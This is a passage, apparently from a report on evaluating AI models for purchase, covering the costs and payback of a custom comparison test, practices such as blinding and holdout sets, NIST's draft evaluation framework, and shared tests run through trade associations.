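Most of the test's cost is staff time. If each of the 400 answers takes three minutes to check, the checking takes 20 hours and costs $1,000 at $50 an hour. Running the models adds $96. Choosing B saves $0.32 a case, so the test pays for itself after about 3,400 cases. A company with 100,000 cases a year would recover the cost in less than two weeks. A shop with 20 cases a week would need more than three years, and both models would probably be obsolete by then.

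An AI model could do some of the marking if staff check a sample of its decisions. The company should also draw the cases at random from recent work and hide which model wrote each answer. It should keep some cases for a second test, because if it tries many models on the same 200 questions, the winner's score will probably be too high, as the top score among Meta's 27 versions on Arena would have been. Past questions may be a poor guide if customers start asking about something new.

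SPEC gives similar advice about compiler settings in its run rules, noting that a complete judgment "often requires testing with the user's own application". In August 2026 NIST published a draft method for organizations to build their own AI tests instead of relying on one-size-fits-all ones, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). NIST (2026) invited procurement specialists to comment on it. Large companies and government departments are most likely to use the method, because they have enough cases to test and staff who can judge the answers. They are also the main buyers who can use detailed test reports or demand missing information from a vendor.

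Smaller buyers could share a test through a trade association, which could collect a few hundred typical questions from accountants or dentists, pay someone to mark the models' answers, and publish the results with prices. Bitkom already does something like this for German public buyers when it suggests minimum scores for PCs. A shared test would fit each member's work less closely than a custom one, but each member would pay only a small part of the cost.

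For a consumer with no time to test, the most useful source is an independent index for the kind of task they have in mind, as long as they treat a gap of a point or two as a tie and then choose by price or convenience. A well-designed label might help them even if they never notice it, by giving developers a reason to improve the product. Publication rules and penalties for false claims can also help, by making the scores in advertisements and news stories more trustworthy.
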